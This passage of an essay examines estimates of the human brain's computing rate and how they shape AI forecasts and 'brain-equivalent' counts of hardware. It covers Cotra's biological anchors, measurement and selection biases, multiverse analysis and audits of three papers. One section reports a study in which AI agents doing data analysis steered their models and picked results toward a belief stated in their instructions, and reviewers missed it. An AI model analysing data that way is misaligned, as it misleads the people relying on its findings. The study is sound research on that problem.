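With growth this fast, the brain figure affects dates much less than it affects headcounts. The formula assumes steady growth, though, and the delay would be much longer if growth slowed before hardware reached the higher requirement.

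### Cotra's forecast and what happened to it

Forecasts of this kind go back decades. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AI would match human abilities in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" estimated the computation needed to train a transformative AI system, rather than a brain's computing rate. A transformative system is one with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution.

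Cotra used six estimates, or anchors, of the training requirement with 2020 methods. *Forecasting*, a textbook appendix on her report, gives their medians and weights:

| Anchor | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight | Uses the human brain figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 1e28 | 5% | yes |
| Neural network, short horizon | 1e32 | 15% | yes |
| Genome | 1e33 | 10% | yes |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 1e34 | 30% | yes |
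| Neural network, long horizon | 1e37 | 20% | yes |
| Evolution | 1e41 | 10% | no |

The neural network anchors are based on the assumption that the system will use about as much compute per second of experience as a human brain. A higher estimate of the brain's compute therefore means that the system needs more compute to run during training, and probably also that it has more parameters and needs more data. If data needs grow in proportion to parameters, a brain estimate ten times higher makes the compute needed for training a hundred times higher.

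The evolution anchor is a separate calculation. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) gives it as 1e16 seconds since the first neurons, times 1e21 animals alive at any time, times 1e4 FLOP/s for a typical animal (about as much as a nematode worm), for a total of 1e41 FLOP. The paper also collects objections from others. Nuño Sempere estimated that simulating the animals' environment would add 5e27 to at least 4e29 FLOP, which is negligible next to 1e41. Another critic argued for simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule, which would raise the anchor to 1e60 FLOP.

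Even that change of 19 orders of magnitude would leave the weighted median of the six anchors at 1e34, because the anchor has only a 10% weight and is already the highest. Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, likewise found that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and that keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the forecast.

Cotra's median date was about 2050, which now looks too late to most forecasters. Alexander traces the error mainly to algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result. Cotra assumed that this progress made compute about 30% more effective each year, but later data from the research group Epoch AI put the gain at about 200%. When hardware growth is included, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold.

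A simplified version of the forecast shows how much this mattered. GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 1e23 FLOP to train, so it was 11 orders of magnitude short of the 1e34 anchor:

11 ÷ log₁₀(3.6) ≈ 20 years

11 ÷ log₁₀(10.7) ≈ 11 years

The error in the growth rate moves the date by nine years. At 3.6-fold growth, the training requirement would have to be wrong by five orders of magnitude to move the date as far. Cotra's model had more parts than this calculation and gave a later date, but the correction has a similar effect on Tom Davidson's 2023 update of it. Alexander reports that the update's forecast moved from 2043 to 2030 when John Crox put in Epoch's figures.

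Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one paper about image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match an older network halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 68% a year. She lowered this rate because she expected slower progress on transformative AI, but she should have raised it. She acknowledged that she had done very little research on algorithmic progress and had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model.

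Some critics questioned Cotra's treatment of algorithmic progress early on. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that a complicated model can depend on one or two parameters. He thought the crucial one was the continued fall in the price of computing, but he also questioned the figure for algorithmic progress. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, objected that Cotra had used single values instead of distributions for inputs such as algorithmic progress, which made the model overconfident. Cotra did discuss which parameters mattered most and let readers change them, but she gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecast. Alexander thinks a formal sensitivity analysis with distributions might have identified algorithmic progress as crucial. However, a range centred on 30%, with an upper limit of 60%, would still have excluded the true value.

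Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, made the more basic objection that the compute used by brains and evolution is a poor guide to how much AI will need, because researchers may discover a completely different way to build it. Ahuja and Schmidt list his recommendation as discarding the anchors completely. His objection is to the model's structure, so changing the weights or widening the ranges cannot answer it.

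In February 2026, Alexander judged that progress had mostly followed the smooth trends Cotra relied on, and that no new approach of the kind he took Yudkowsky to expect had appeared. But he considered Yudkowsky basically right that AI would come earlier than Cotra's median, either because existing methods would work sooner than she expected or because somebody would find better ones.

Effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, so an error of one order of magnitude in the training requirement moves the forecast date by only about a year. The revised date of 2030 therefore does not show that the anchors were correct. Even if transformative AI arrives then, the brain figure behind the forecast could be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

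## How choosing favourable figures biases the comparison

A sensitivity analysis covers the whole range of an input, but a writer who wants a headline has to pick one value. If the writer picks it partly because of the headline it gives, the result has a selection bias that sampling around that value won't reveal.

Selection can also happen long before anyone writes a headline. Electrodes pick up only some neurons, only some experts agree to an interview, and some numbers are copied from textbook to textbook unchecked. These effects can bias the brain figure upwards or downwards.

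### Neurons that electrodes miss

For decades, most recordings of firing rates in living brains came from single metal electrodes. Levenstein and Okun (2022), in *Logarithmically scaled, gamma distributed neuronal spiking*, describe how an experimenter advanced the electrode slowly through the cortex, looking for vigorous spiking. This search favoured fast-firing cells. *Past, present and future of spike sorting techniques* estimates that about a hundred neurons should be close enough for one electrode to detect, yet researchers generally report fewer than ten.

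In 2005, Shoham and colleagues suggested that recordings overlook large numbers of neurons that rarely fire. Carlsmith cites an estimate that over 90% of neurons in the cat's primary visual cortex may be "silent". If the recorded average came entirely from the other 10%, the true average firing rate would be a tenth as high, and an estimate of the brain's compute based on the recordings would be ten times too high.

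Later evidence suggests a much smaller correction. Some neurons may go undetected because the electrode damages tissue or because the probe's material blocks their signals. Researchers can record without searching for spikes by placing a glass pipette beside one cell at a time. With this method, O'Connor and colleagues found that only 14 of 106 cells in a touch-sensitive area of the mouse cortex fired less than once every 100 seconds. Levenstein and Okun estimate that about 15% of cells there are silent and conclude that most of the "missing" neurons fire slowly. The dispute continues, though. *Stimulation-mediated reverse engineering of silent neural networks* cites evidence that more than half of the brain's neurons are silent, but it counts cells that fire at very low frequencies as silent, which may be a looser definition.

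Newer probes record from many neurons at once, and experimenters insert them without searching for active cells, but the probes still miss some neurons. *Reconciling functional differences in populations of neurons* calculates that the yield of one set of probes implied 42,000 neurons per cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, where the known density of excitatory cells is about 90,000. According to Levenstein and Okun, the missed cells leave background spikes that software can't assign to individual neurons, typically 20% to 50% as many as the identified neurons produce. If the probes identify half of the neurons and the other half produce all of the background spikes, the true average rate is 60% to 75% of the recorded one. The recordings would then inflate the brain figure by a factor of less than two.

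The average firing rate can still be high after correcting for the missing cells. The curve that Levenstein and Okun fitted to O'Connor's data implies an average of about 7 spikes per second, largely because a quarter of the cells fire more than 10 times per second. That is well above Carlsmith's range of 0.1 to 1 for the human brain. He bases that range mainly on the brain's energy supply, which does not depend on which cells an electrode detects.

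Electrode bias raises the recorded firing rate, which raises the estimate of the brain's compute and lowers the number of brain-equivalents. This effect comes from how the instrument works, so it can occur even if nobody favours the result.

### Which experts agree to talk

Carlsmith warns that the people he interviewed were not a representative sample of their field. They had expertise relevant to his project and were willing to discuss it, and other interviewees had recommended some of them. He thinks these filters plausibly favoured people sympathetic to lower estimates of brain compute. A neuroscientist who considers the question premature may be less willing to discuss it.

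Suppose experts' estimates of the exponent follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, and only experts with below-median estimates agree to be interviewed. The average interviewee's estimate would then be 0.8 orders of magnitude below the average expert's, which would multiply the number of brain-equivalents by about six. Real selection is unlikely to be that strict.

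Carlsmith also suspects a strong selection effect among attendees of the 2007 Oxford workshop on brain emulation, though he doesn't say in which direction it biased the results. People who attend such a workshop probably think emulation is feasible, which could lead them to favour simpler models.

The models that experts know best may also be an unrepresentative sample. Carlsmith notes that neuroscientists may neglect a model because it takes too much compute to run or because they lack the data to fit it. Konrad Kording told him that the field pays little attention to how ion channels change with experience, since current techniques measure those changes very badly. If complicated models get less study for these reasons, their absence from the literature is weak evidence that the brain can work without the processes they describe.

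### Numbers that nobody checks

*The search for true numbers of neurons and glial cells* (2016), a review of 150 years of cell counting, found that studies of brain tissue had always supported a ratio of about one glial cell per neuron. Yet for half a century, the accepted view was that the human brain had 100 billion neurons and a trillion glial cells, or ten glia per neuron. That consensus broke down only after researchers developed a faster counting method, which dissolves brain tissue into a suspension of cell nuclei and uses a stain to tell neurons from other cells.

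In *Know Your Neurons*, the science writers Yuhas and Jabr say they had repeated a textbook claim that glia outnumber neurons by as much as 50 to one. After readers objected, they searched the literature and found no published study that directly supported even ten to one for the whole human brain. Claus Hilgetag, a researcher in Hamburg, had also looked for the original source without success. One of his colleagues vaguely remembered hearing that the ratio began as a misremembered detail from a conference talk.

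Ben Barres, a Stanford neurobiologist who was writing about glia for a leading textbook, did not accept the correction. He calculated from the growth of DNA in developing brains that glia make up at least 80% of brain cells. But his data excluded the cerebellum, which holds most of the brain's neurons. The new method gives nearly the same result for the cerebral cortex alone, about 61 billion glia and 16 billion neurons, or 79% glia. Barres's calculation therefore supports a high ratio of glia to neurons only outside the cerebellum.

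The old ratio of ten glial cells per neuron could have seriously distorted a brain-compute estimate. Suppose a brain's neurons take 1e15 FLOP/s, and an estimator allows as much compute for each glial cell as for each neuron. With one glial cell per neuron, the total is 2e15 FLOP/s, and China's 2,185 EFLOPS equals 1.1 million brains. With ten, the total is 1.1e16 FLOP/s, and the same compute equals only 200,000 brains.

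The newer count of 86 billion neurons comes from the brains of four men, but people now repeat it as confidently as the older figure of 100 billion. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculates that such a small sample shows only that the average for men is probably between 73 and 99 billion. The only other whole-brain study he found used the same method on five elderly women and got an average of 67 billion, with a range of about 61 to 73 billion for the true mean. He found no clear explanation for the difference and no clear source for the older figure.

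Uncertainty about the number of neurons has little effect on the number of brain-equivalents. Using 61 billion neurons instead of 100 billion would lower a neuron-based estimate of the brain's compute by about 40%. The assumed firing rate matters far more, since using 100 spikes per second instead of 1 makes the estimate of compute at synapses a hundred times higher.

### What each choice favours

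An analyst who has gathered the evidence still has to choose a brain figure and a machine figure. Each choice makes some conclusions look stronger:

| Conclusion | Helpful brain figure | Helpful figure for conventional machines |
|---|---|---|
| A country or company has enormous computing power | Low | High |
| Hardware is already good enough for human-level AI | Low | High |
| Human-level AI is far off | High | Low |
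| The brain is far more efficient than chips | High | Low |
| Brain-like hardware deserves more investment | High | Low |

In *Could brain-inspired computers run on the same amount of power*, Riaz argues for brain-like hardware by contrasting the brain's 20 watts with the vast infrastructure that AI systems can require. A higher estimate of the brain's compute makes that contrast more dramatic. The abstract of *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* gives only the higher of the preprint's two maximum estimates, 6.24e18 rather than 1.72e18 FLOP/s. The preprint also rates computer chips in FP64, a format in which AI chips are slow.

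Choosing what to measure can matter as much as choosing a number. In *This article is more powerful than the human brain*, the neuroscientist Burnett (2025) responded to a news report that Meta was planning a lab to develop AI exceeding the powers of the human brain. He pointed out that any working AI system is already more powerful than a brain if power means watts.

We can't infer someone's motive from the side their figure favours. A low estimate for the brain is useful both to a company boasting about its data centre and to a campaigner warning people about it. Carlsmith uses lower firing rates than many of his experts, which favours machines, but he bases them on the energy that spikes consume. To judge his choice, we need to examine the evidence on energy use rather than guess at his motives.

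### How much selection can change the count

Suppose five independent estimates of brain compute have errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. The lowest of the five will, on average, be 1.16 orders of magnitude below the mean, so a writer who always uses it multiplies the number of brain-equivalents by 10^1.16, or about 15. If the mean exponent is 15, China's count rises from 2.2 million to 32 million.

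The value 1.16 is the average number of standard deviations by which the lowest of five estimates falls below the mean. The chance that all five estimates are above a given value is the chance that a single estimate is above it, raised to the fifth power. This gives the probability distribution of the lowest estimate, from which the average is calculated. With ten estimates to choose from, the lowest is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, and the writer gains a factor of 35.

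Real estimates share methods and inputs, so they aren't independent. We can write each estimate's error as a shared part plus a part of its own. The shared part moves every estimate equally, so a writer can't gain anything by choosing among them on that basis. If any two estimates have correlation *r*, the standard deviation of the separate parts is √(1 − r) times the total, so:

expected gap = c × s × √(1 − r)

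Here *s* is the standard deviation in orders of magnitude, and *c* is 1.16 for five estimates or 1.54 for ten. The table gives the resulting multiplier for s = 1:

| Number of estimates | Independent | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 15 | 6.6 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 35 | 12 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 74 | 21 | 3.9 |

Choosing the most favourable of many versions of the same synapse count biases the comparison much less than choosing among different methods, but any error the versions share remains.

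Avoiding the most extreme estimate reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. On average, the second-lowest of ten independent estimates is still one order of magnitude below the mean, so using it multiplies the count by 10, even though it looks more moderate than the lowest.

A favourable machine figure multiplies the exaggeration. If China's chips sustain 40% of their rated speed, using the rated total of 2,185 EFLOPS instead of 874 inflates the count by a factor of 2.5. Also using the lowest of five brain estimates makes the count 36 times too high. If the chips are also idle half the time, the count is 73 times too high.

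Comparisons based on a single chip can be exaggerated even more, because chipmakers advertise many speeds for the same chip. NVIDIA's Rubin reaches 4 PFLOPS in FP16. At 40% utilisation that is 1.6 PFLOPS, or 1.6 brains if one brain equals 1e15 FLOP/s. Dividing the chip's FP4 peak of 50 PFLOPS by the lowest of five brain estimates instead gives about 730 brains.

### How honest analysts end up selecting

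These calculations apply to an analyst who looks at all the estimates and takes the lowest, but selection can happen even if the analyst calculates only one result. In 2013, the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken described a "garden of forking paths", in which researchers make reasonable choices that depend on what they have seen in the data. Different data would have led them to other choices that seemed just as reasonable.

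For example, suppose a writer expects China's brain count to be huge, starts with 1e17 FLOP/s per brain and gets 22,000. That looks too low, so the writer checks the inputs, finds the energy evidence for low firing rates and revises the brain figure downward. If the first answer had been 220 million, the writer might never have checked. Each correction could be sound, but the writer would be looking mainly for errors that made the count too low.

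Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, observed this process step by step using AI agents as data analysts. They gave each agent a dataset and one of four research questions, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. For each question, half the agents had instructions stating one belief about the answer, and half had instructions stating an opposing belief. All were told to analyse the data rigorously, and none were told to get a particular result. Each agent tried 100 statistical models over ten rounds and then chose one to report.

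The two groups started with nearly identical results, which diverged as they decided what to try next and diverged further when they chose which result to report. On immigration, when a simple model gave a negative effect, one agent that favoured immigration treated it as a flaw to correct with further adjustments, while an agent that opposed immigration treated a similar result as evidence. The final gap between the groups was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views who had analysed the same data. A smaller gap remained even after Miao and colleagues scrambled the data so that it contained no real effect.

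Reviewing the final reports did little to expose the problem. An AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 137 of the 160 analyses. Most of the human reviewers passed 31 of the 40 analyses in a sample. A reader who checks only whether each input to a brain-compute estimate is defensible could likewise miss that the writer tried several and kept the most convenient.

### Comparing the headline with the alternatives

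One way to detect selection is to calculate the other results the writer could have reported. In 2016, Sara Steegen and colleagues proposed multiverse analysis, which calculates a result for every reasonable combination of choices. Uri Simonsohn and colleagues developed a similar method, specification-curve analysis, which plots the results from lowest to highest and marks the choices behind each one underneath.

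A small sensitivity analysis of China's brain count needs only 12 combinations. It uses low, middle and high brain figures, based on Carlsmith's ranges for synapses, firing rate and FLOPs per spike. Each is calculated under two counting rules, one that counts only spikes and one that updates every synapse each millisecond. Each result is then compared with two machine figures, the rated total and 40% of it.

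| Counting rule | Inputs | Brain figure (FLOP/s) | Brains at 2,185 EFLOPS | Brains at 874 EFLOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spikes | Low | 1e13 | 220 million | 87 million |
| Spikes | Middle | 1e15 | 2.2 million | 870,000 |
| Spikes | High | 1e17 | 22,000 | 8,700 |
| Time steps | Low | 1e17 | 22,000 | 8,700 |
| Time steps | Middle | 3.2e18 | 690 | 280 |
| Time steps | High | 1e20 | 22 | 9 |

A headline of 220 million brains uses the highest of the 12 results. The more familiar 2.2 million is the third highest, and the median lies between 8,700 and 22,000. Every result above 22,000 depends on counting spikes, while the choice of machine figure changes the result by at most a factor of 2.5. The counting rule is therefore the first thing to examine when challenging the headline.

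*When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) makes such comparisons easier by dividing each alternative result by the published one and marking the choices that most often overturn the finding. If the published result is 2.2 million brains, the ratios here range from 0.000004 to 100.

Comparing a headline estimate with its alternatives can also support the writer's choice. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) reports a main estimate of −0.474, at the 62nd percentile of 200 alternatives. This is slightly weaker than their median of −0.533, so the estimate was not chosen for being the most dramatic.

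But the percentile isn't a probability, because the 12 brain counts share most of their inputs and listing them side by side treats them as equally plausible. If we instead give time-step counting a total weight of 10%, the median rises to 870,000, and 45% of the weight is on results of 2.2 million or more. The extreme brain figures are also less likely than the middle one.

Miao and colleagues quantify this with the m-value, the probability that another analysis would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. In the grid, 220 million has an m-value of 1/12, or 8%, with equal weights, and 15% if time-step counting gets a weight of 10%. They estimate the distribution of possible results by having AI agents carry out many analyses. When they applied this method to the human immigration study, 13.5% of the reported results were in the most extreme 5% of the distribution. Random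 choice would put about 5% there, so this suggests some selection, provided the agents' analyses are a fair sample of what people might have done.

A formal version of specification-curve analysis tests whether the median of all the results is statistically significant. *Specification analysis for technology use and teenager well-being* (2022) argues that this test is problematic, though the curve is still useful for showing how much the results vary. The median of a grid of brain-compute estimates has no special status either, because it depends on which rows someone chose to include. Adding five more versions of time-step counting would lower the median without adding any evidence about brains.

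### When it is fair to pick one figure

A writer could object that the evidence favours some combinations over others. For example, there are good reasons to count spikes instead of time steps, and to use a machine's sustained rate instead of its peak rate. Giving bad options the same prominence as good ones would also mislead readers.

This objection is right, and a single figure can be legitimate if the reason for choosing it would have led to the same choice even if the answer had been less welcome. A writer can show this by stating a rule for choosing figures before doing the calculation, then following it even when the result weakens their argument.

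Medical researchers and economists often register their analysis plans before they see the data. *"Post" Pre-Analysis Plans* (2025) allows researchers to add analyses later, as long as they announce the changes and still report the planned results. A writer could do the same for brain counts by committing to 1e15 FLOP/s per brain and the rated FP16 total. The September total of 2,592 EFLOPS would then give 2.6 million brains. If new neuroscience later supported 1e16, the writer would publish both 2.6 million and 260,000 and explain the change.

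Committing in advance to a rule for choosing the brain figure is less convincing here than in a medical trial, because the main estimates of brain compute are already public. Anyone who writes a rule today can work out what result it gives for China. The rule still prevents the writer from changing the brain figure when the next total comes out, or from using a different one for another country.

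The rule also has to be specific enough for someone else to follow. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) describes a test in which AI analysts were given one human team's documented method for studying red cards in soccer and could depart from it where they saw good reason. Their estimates clustered around the team's original result, and the remaining variation came from choices the team had not documented. A rule such as "use the best evidence on firing rates" would probably fail this kind of test, since Carlsmith and many of his experts chose different rates.

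Carlsmith did not set a rule in advance for choosing figures. He says his low and high values for synapses, firing decisions and learning are not fully independent, which partly explains why their ranges are so similar. The three ranges therefore do not separately confirm 1e13 to 1e17. But he also lists reasons why the range could be too low or too high, and discloses that his choice of interviewees may have favoured low estimates, so readers can use this information to argue against him.

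Readers can often check whether a writer applies the same standard in both directions. For example, someone who counts only spikes usually argues that updating an inactive synapse just adds zero, so they should not use a chip's sparse peak, which counts multiplications by zero that the chip skips. A writer who dismisses 1e21 FLOP/s because it is extrapolated from one simulated cell should be equally cautious about 1e12, which is extrapolated from the retina.

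A comparison can also be suspicious if its many choices all favour the same conclusion. Suppose a writer chooses a firing rate, the FLOPs per spike, a counting rule, a number format, and a peak or sustained rate. If each choice were made by coin toss, all five would favour the machine 1 time in 32. The choices aren't random, and there may be good reasons for all five, so the pattern is a reason to ask the writer to explain them, but it doesn't prove bias.

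The easiest way to detect this bias is to check whether a writer uses the same brain figure for different claims. AI hardware performs about 1e12 operations per joule in sustained use, and the brain runs on 20 watts. A claim that the brain is 1,000 times as efficient therefore implies a brain figure of 2e16 FLOP/s. At that figure, China's 2,185 EFLOPS equals about 110,000 brains. A writer who claims both that efficiency and a count in the millions has used two different brain figures.

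## What a published comparison should report

If a writer publishes the inputs to a comparison, readers can easily spot the use of two different brain figures, a sparse peak, or a one-sided choice of estimates. These problems are almost impossible to spot from a headline such as "2.2 million brains" alone.

Papers that compare machines with brains don't share a reporting format. Sharma, Shiller, and Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy, each disclose different things. A useful checklist therefore has to draw on more general standards.

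### What general standards contribute

The most developed rules come from measurement science. JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023) introduces a set of documents known as the GUM. Eight international bodies support it, including the International Organization for Standardization and the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM).

According to BIPM's *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* (GUM), a measured value is incomplete without a statement of its uncertainty. The GUM calls for a clear definition of the quantity, the uncertainty of each input, and enough detail for someone else to repeat or update the calculation. It also lists a supplement on Monte Carlo simulation and a document on conformity assessment, which means judging whether something meets a specification when the measurement is uncertain. A writer who claims "more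 than a million brains" has much the same problem, because the estimate being compared with that threshold is uncertain.

The GUM is an imperfect fit because it is mainly for quantities with essentially one true value, while "brain-equivalent" has at least four meanings. It also separates uncertainty calculated from repeated measurements from uncertainty judged from other evidence. Nearly all the uncertainty in a brain figure is judged, so a bare "±" copied from laboratory practice would make the figure look more certain than it is.

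Andrea Saltelli and colleagues published a manifesto for responsible modelling in *Nature* in 2020, with problems like this in mind. They ask modellers to test their assumptions, avoid complexity that the evidence can't support, explain the purpose of a model's framing, consider how people might misuse the numbers, and admit what they don't know. Saltelli also helped develop sensitivity auditing, which extends sensitivity analysis to the motives and choices behind a model. An auditor asks, for example, whether the modeller has understated or exaggerated an uncertainty to suit a conclusion.

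Preregistration adds one more requirement, which is to fix the rule for choosing the brain figure before seeing the count.

### The checklist

| What to report | Why |
|---|---|
| What "equivalent" means | Doing a brain's tasks might take 1e15 FLOP/s and emulating its electrical activity 1e22, a ten-million-fold difference. |
| The brain figure, its source and the reason for choosing it | Readers can check that the source supports the figure and that the writer didn't pick it for its result. |
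| The range, and what it covers | A spread of published estimates, one author's plausible range and a 90% interval are different things. |
| The machine figure's number format, and whether it is a peak or sustained rate | The rated speed of one Rubin chip varies 1,500-fold with the format. |
| Whether each figure is a rate or a total | FLOP/s and FLOP look alike but can't be compared directly. |
| Which structural alternatives the writer tried | Counting time steps instead of spikes lowers the median count about 3,000-fold. |
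| The median, with an interval | The mean can be many times the median, and both can pass for "the average". |
| The brain figure at which the conclusion reverses | Readers can judge the claim without settling on a brain figure of their own. |

Here is how the three papers do:

| | Sharma | Shiller | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | A yardstick; tasks or emulation left open | Capacity to run AI systems with mind-like traits | Compute for AI to replace a worker on the hardest tasks |
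| Brain figure (FLOP/s) | 1e16 | 1e15 | 3e16 |
| Range (FLOP/s) | 1e15 to 1e17, later 1e18 | 1.4e12 to 1e15, including non-human benchmarks | 3e14 to 3e18 |
| Machine figure | Sustained, 16-bit or lower | Peak, no single format | Peak, reduced tenfold for other uses |
| Rate or total | Both, clearly separated | Rate | Both, with rates per year |
| Structural alternatives | Described but not calculated | Smaller brains and language models | None for the brain figure |
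| Median and interval | Central value, give or take 1.5 to 2 orders | Scenarios | Default with an adjustable range |
| Reversal point | Not given | Not given | Not given, but users can look for it |

### When a conclusion goes beyond its range

Sharma lists every parameter with its uncertainty, uses a sustained rate instead of a chipmaker's peak, and describes the results as upper limits on capacity, not as cognition that anyone has achieved. The machine estimate has only a small flaw. Sharma lowers the hardware's efficiency to account for cooling and other factors, then divides by 1.3 to account for cooling again, which could make the machine figure up to a quarter too low.

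Sharma is less consistent about the brain estimate, giving the range in the literature as 1e15 to 1e17 FLOP/s when introducing it and as 1e15 to 1e18 when discussing sensitivity. The stated error remains one order of magnitude in either direction, so an estimate of 1e16 has an upper bound of 1e17, below the 1e18 in the second range.

Sharma cites the 2008 roadmap on brain emulation for both ranges. The roadmap's workshop preferred a band of 1e18 to 1e25, and even the wider range reaches only the bottom of it. Sharma could reasonably leave the band out of a count based on tasks, and notes that emulation has requirements the paper doesn't address. But the paper never commits to such a count, and at one point it equates 1e10 brain-equivalents with "roughly one digital mind per inhabitant", despite warning against reading the unit that way.

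Sharma's other main source for the brain figure is the 2021 article by Levy and Calvert. It supports Sharma's claim that about 95% of neural energy goes to communication, since Levy and Calvert estimate that communication uses 35 times as much energy as computation. It doesn't support a range in FLOP/s, because they measure computation in bits. Even ignoring the difference in units, their figure of about 7 bits per second for each of the cortex's 16 billion neurons gives a total of about 1e11, far below 1e16. Sharma also doesn't show how the 95% leads to 1e16, or whether it should raise or lower the brain figure.

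The 2024 brain count has an arithmetic problem too. Sharma's estimate of 1.8e21 to 1.1e22 FLOP/s for the world's AI hardware gives these counts, depending on AI's share of data-centre computing:

| Brain figure (FLOP/s) | Brains, if AI's share was 5% | Brains, if AI's share was 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1e15 | 1.8 million | 11 million |
| 1e16 | 180,000 | 1.1 million |
| 1e17 | 18,000 | 110,000 |
| 1e18 | 1,800 | 11,000 |

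Sharma reports 1e5 to 1e7 brain-equivalents for brain figures of 1e15 to 1e17. The top is right, but the bottom should be about 18,000.

In the sensitivity discussion, Sharma then calls it a robust conclusion that the Earth "already supplies tens of millions of digital brain-equivalents", but no cell in the table is that high. Even with the larger AI share, the count would reach 20 million only if the brain figure were below 5.4e14, which is outside both of Sharma's ranges. Another of Sharma's tables does give 20 million brains, but it assumes that 1% of the world's energy goes to machine cognition. All data centres together used 0.24%, and AI used only part of that.

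The projection for 2030 is also too high. Sharma expects data centres to use 1.1e11 watts by then, with AI taking 20% to 60% of their computing. At today's efficiency, AI's share would equal 1.7 million to 5.1 million brains at 1e16 FLOP/s each. Reaching the published projection of 10 million to 100 million would require either an estimate of the brain's compute near the bottom of the range or a gain in efficiency that Sharma doesn't mention at that point.

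A comparison of power use implies another brain figure. Sharma writes that a 20-watt cortex outperforms several hundred to several thousand watts of AI hardware. At 1e12 operations per joule, that range would correspond to a brain figure between a few times 1e14 and a few times 1e15 FLOP/s. Matching 1e16 FLOP/s would take 10,000 watts.

Sharma's other "robust" conclusion is that a Type I civilisation, which uses about as much power as its planet receives in sunlight, would have many orders of magnitude more machine cognition per person than biology supplies. If 10 billion people put all of that power into computing, each would have 1e18 FLOP/s, which is 100 brains at Sharma's central figure, or two orders of magnitude more than biology supplies. If a brain needs 1e18 FLOP/s, the top of the wider range, each person would have only one extra brain, or a hundredth of a brain if 1% of the power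 went to computing. The conclusion is robust for a Type II civilisation, which uses the whole output of its star.

Sharma's main finding about the present is that today's energy supply could run roughly 1,800 to 11,000 times as much AI computation as the world performed in 2024. This ratio doesn't depend on the brain figure, because both quantities are in FLOP/s. Sharma would have had much better reason to call this conclusion robust.

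### When every alternative points the same way

Shiller asks how many digital minds the world's chips could run. He considers how to estimate the brain's computing rate, decides that the question is "worth a report of its own", and defers to Carlsmith's central estimate of 1e15 FLOP/s. That is a sensible way to choose a figure, and Shiller names the source and explains what the figure measures. But he leaves out Carlsmith's range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s.

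He handles the uncertainty by trying other benchmarks instead:

- The parts of a human brain that matter most to having a mind, at 1e14 FLOP/s.
- A mouse brain, at 7e13 in his table. In the text he divides 1e15 by 1,000 and gets 1e12.
- Llama-3 405B, a large language model, at 8e14.
- Llama-2 7B, a small one, at 1.4e12.

For the language models, he assumes that 100 tokens equal one second of a mind's activity and that each token takes two FLOPs per parameter. With 405 billion parameters, that gives 8.1e13 FLOP/s, so the published 8e14 is ten times too high. The figure for Llama-2 7B is correct.

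All four alternatives are below 1e15, so each of them raises the number of minds. There are arguments for smaller units. Shiller points out that much of the brain controls the body, and that future AI systems are unlikely to copy biology. But a reader who sees five benchmarks may assume they cover the uncertainty in both directions, when none of them covers the possibility that a human brain needs more than 1e15.

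The choice matters because the compute-based columns in Shiller's summary table use Llama-2 7B, the smallest unit. A footnote discloses this. The table below takes his moderate forecast for world computing capacity, gives 0.01% of it to digital minds as he does, and changes only the unit:

| Year | Llama-2 7B (published) | 1e13 FLOP/s | 1e15 FLOP/s | 1e17 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 44 million | 6.2 million | 62,000 | 620 |
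| 2035 | 530 million | 75 million | 750,000 | 7,500 |
| 2050 | 2.3 billion | 330 million | 3.3 million | 33,000 |

Shiller gives a wider range later in the paper. With either Llama-2 7B or a full human brain as the unit, and either 0.01% or 0.1% as the share of compute, he gets between 60,000 and 400 million minds by 2030. The range spans 3.9 orders of magnitude, 2.9 from the choice of unit and 1 from the share. Adding Carlsmith's upper figure would lower the bottom of the range to about 600.

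Shiller's main conclusion is that computing capacity probably won't limit the number of digital minds, and a reversal point would have helped here. His consumer model gives a median demand of 253 million minds in 2035. He assumes that a virtual friend is active for six hours a week. If all 253 million minds were active for that long, and their hours were evenly spread, about 9 million would be active at once. The top of the range he finds most plausible is a 0.1% share of the world's compute, which would give each active mind 8e14 FLOP/s under his moderate forecast.

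So supply meets demand at that share if a mind needs less than about 8e14 FLOP/s. Llama-2 7B needs far less than that, and a brain at 1e15 needs slightly more. At 1e17, the minds would need 12% of the world's compute, more than the 10% that Shiller treats as the upper limit. He argues, reasonably, that strong demand would lead companies to build more chips and use them better. His conclusion therefore looks sound for small and medium-sized minds, but he hasn't tested it for large ones.

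For the machines, he uses peak rates, says that nobody achieves them, and accounts for the difference in the share for digital minds. His starting capacity of 1.3e22 FLOP/s from about 5 million Blackwell-equivalent chips implies 2.6e15 FLOP/s per chip. That falls between the 32-bit and 16-bit ratings in his own chip table, and he doesn't specify which format he means.

### Does an efficient brain mean that AI needs more compute?

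GATE uses an estimate of the brain's compute to set how much computing an AI system needs to replace a worker. That requirement determines how many "digital workers" a given stock of chips can supply, though GATE doesn't publish a count of brain equivalents.

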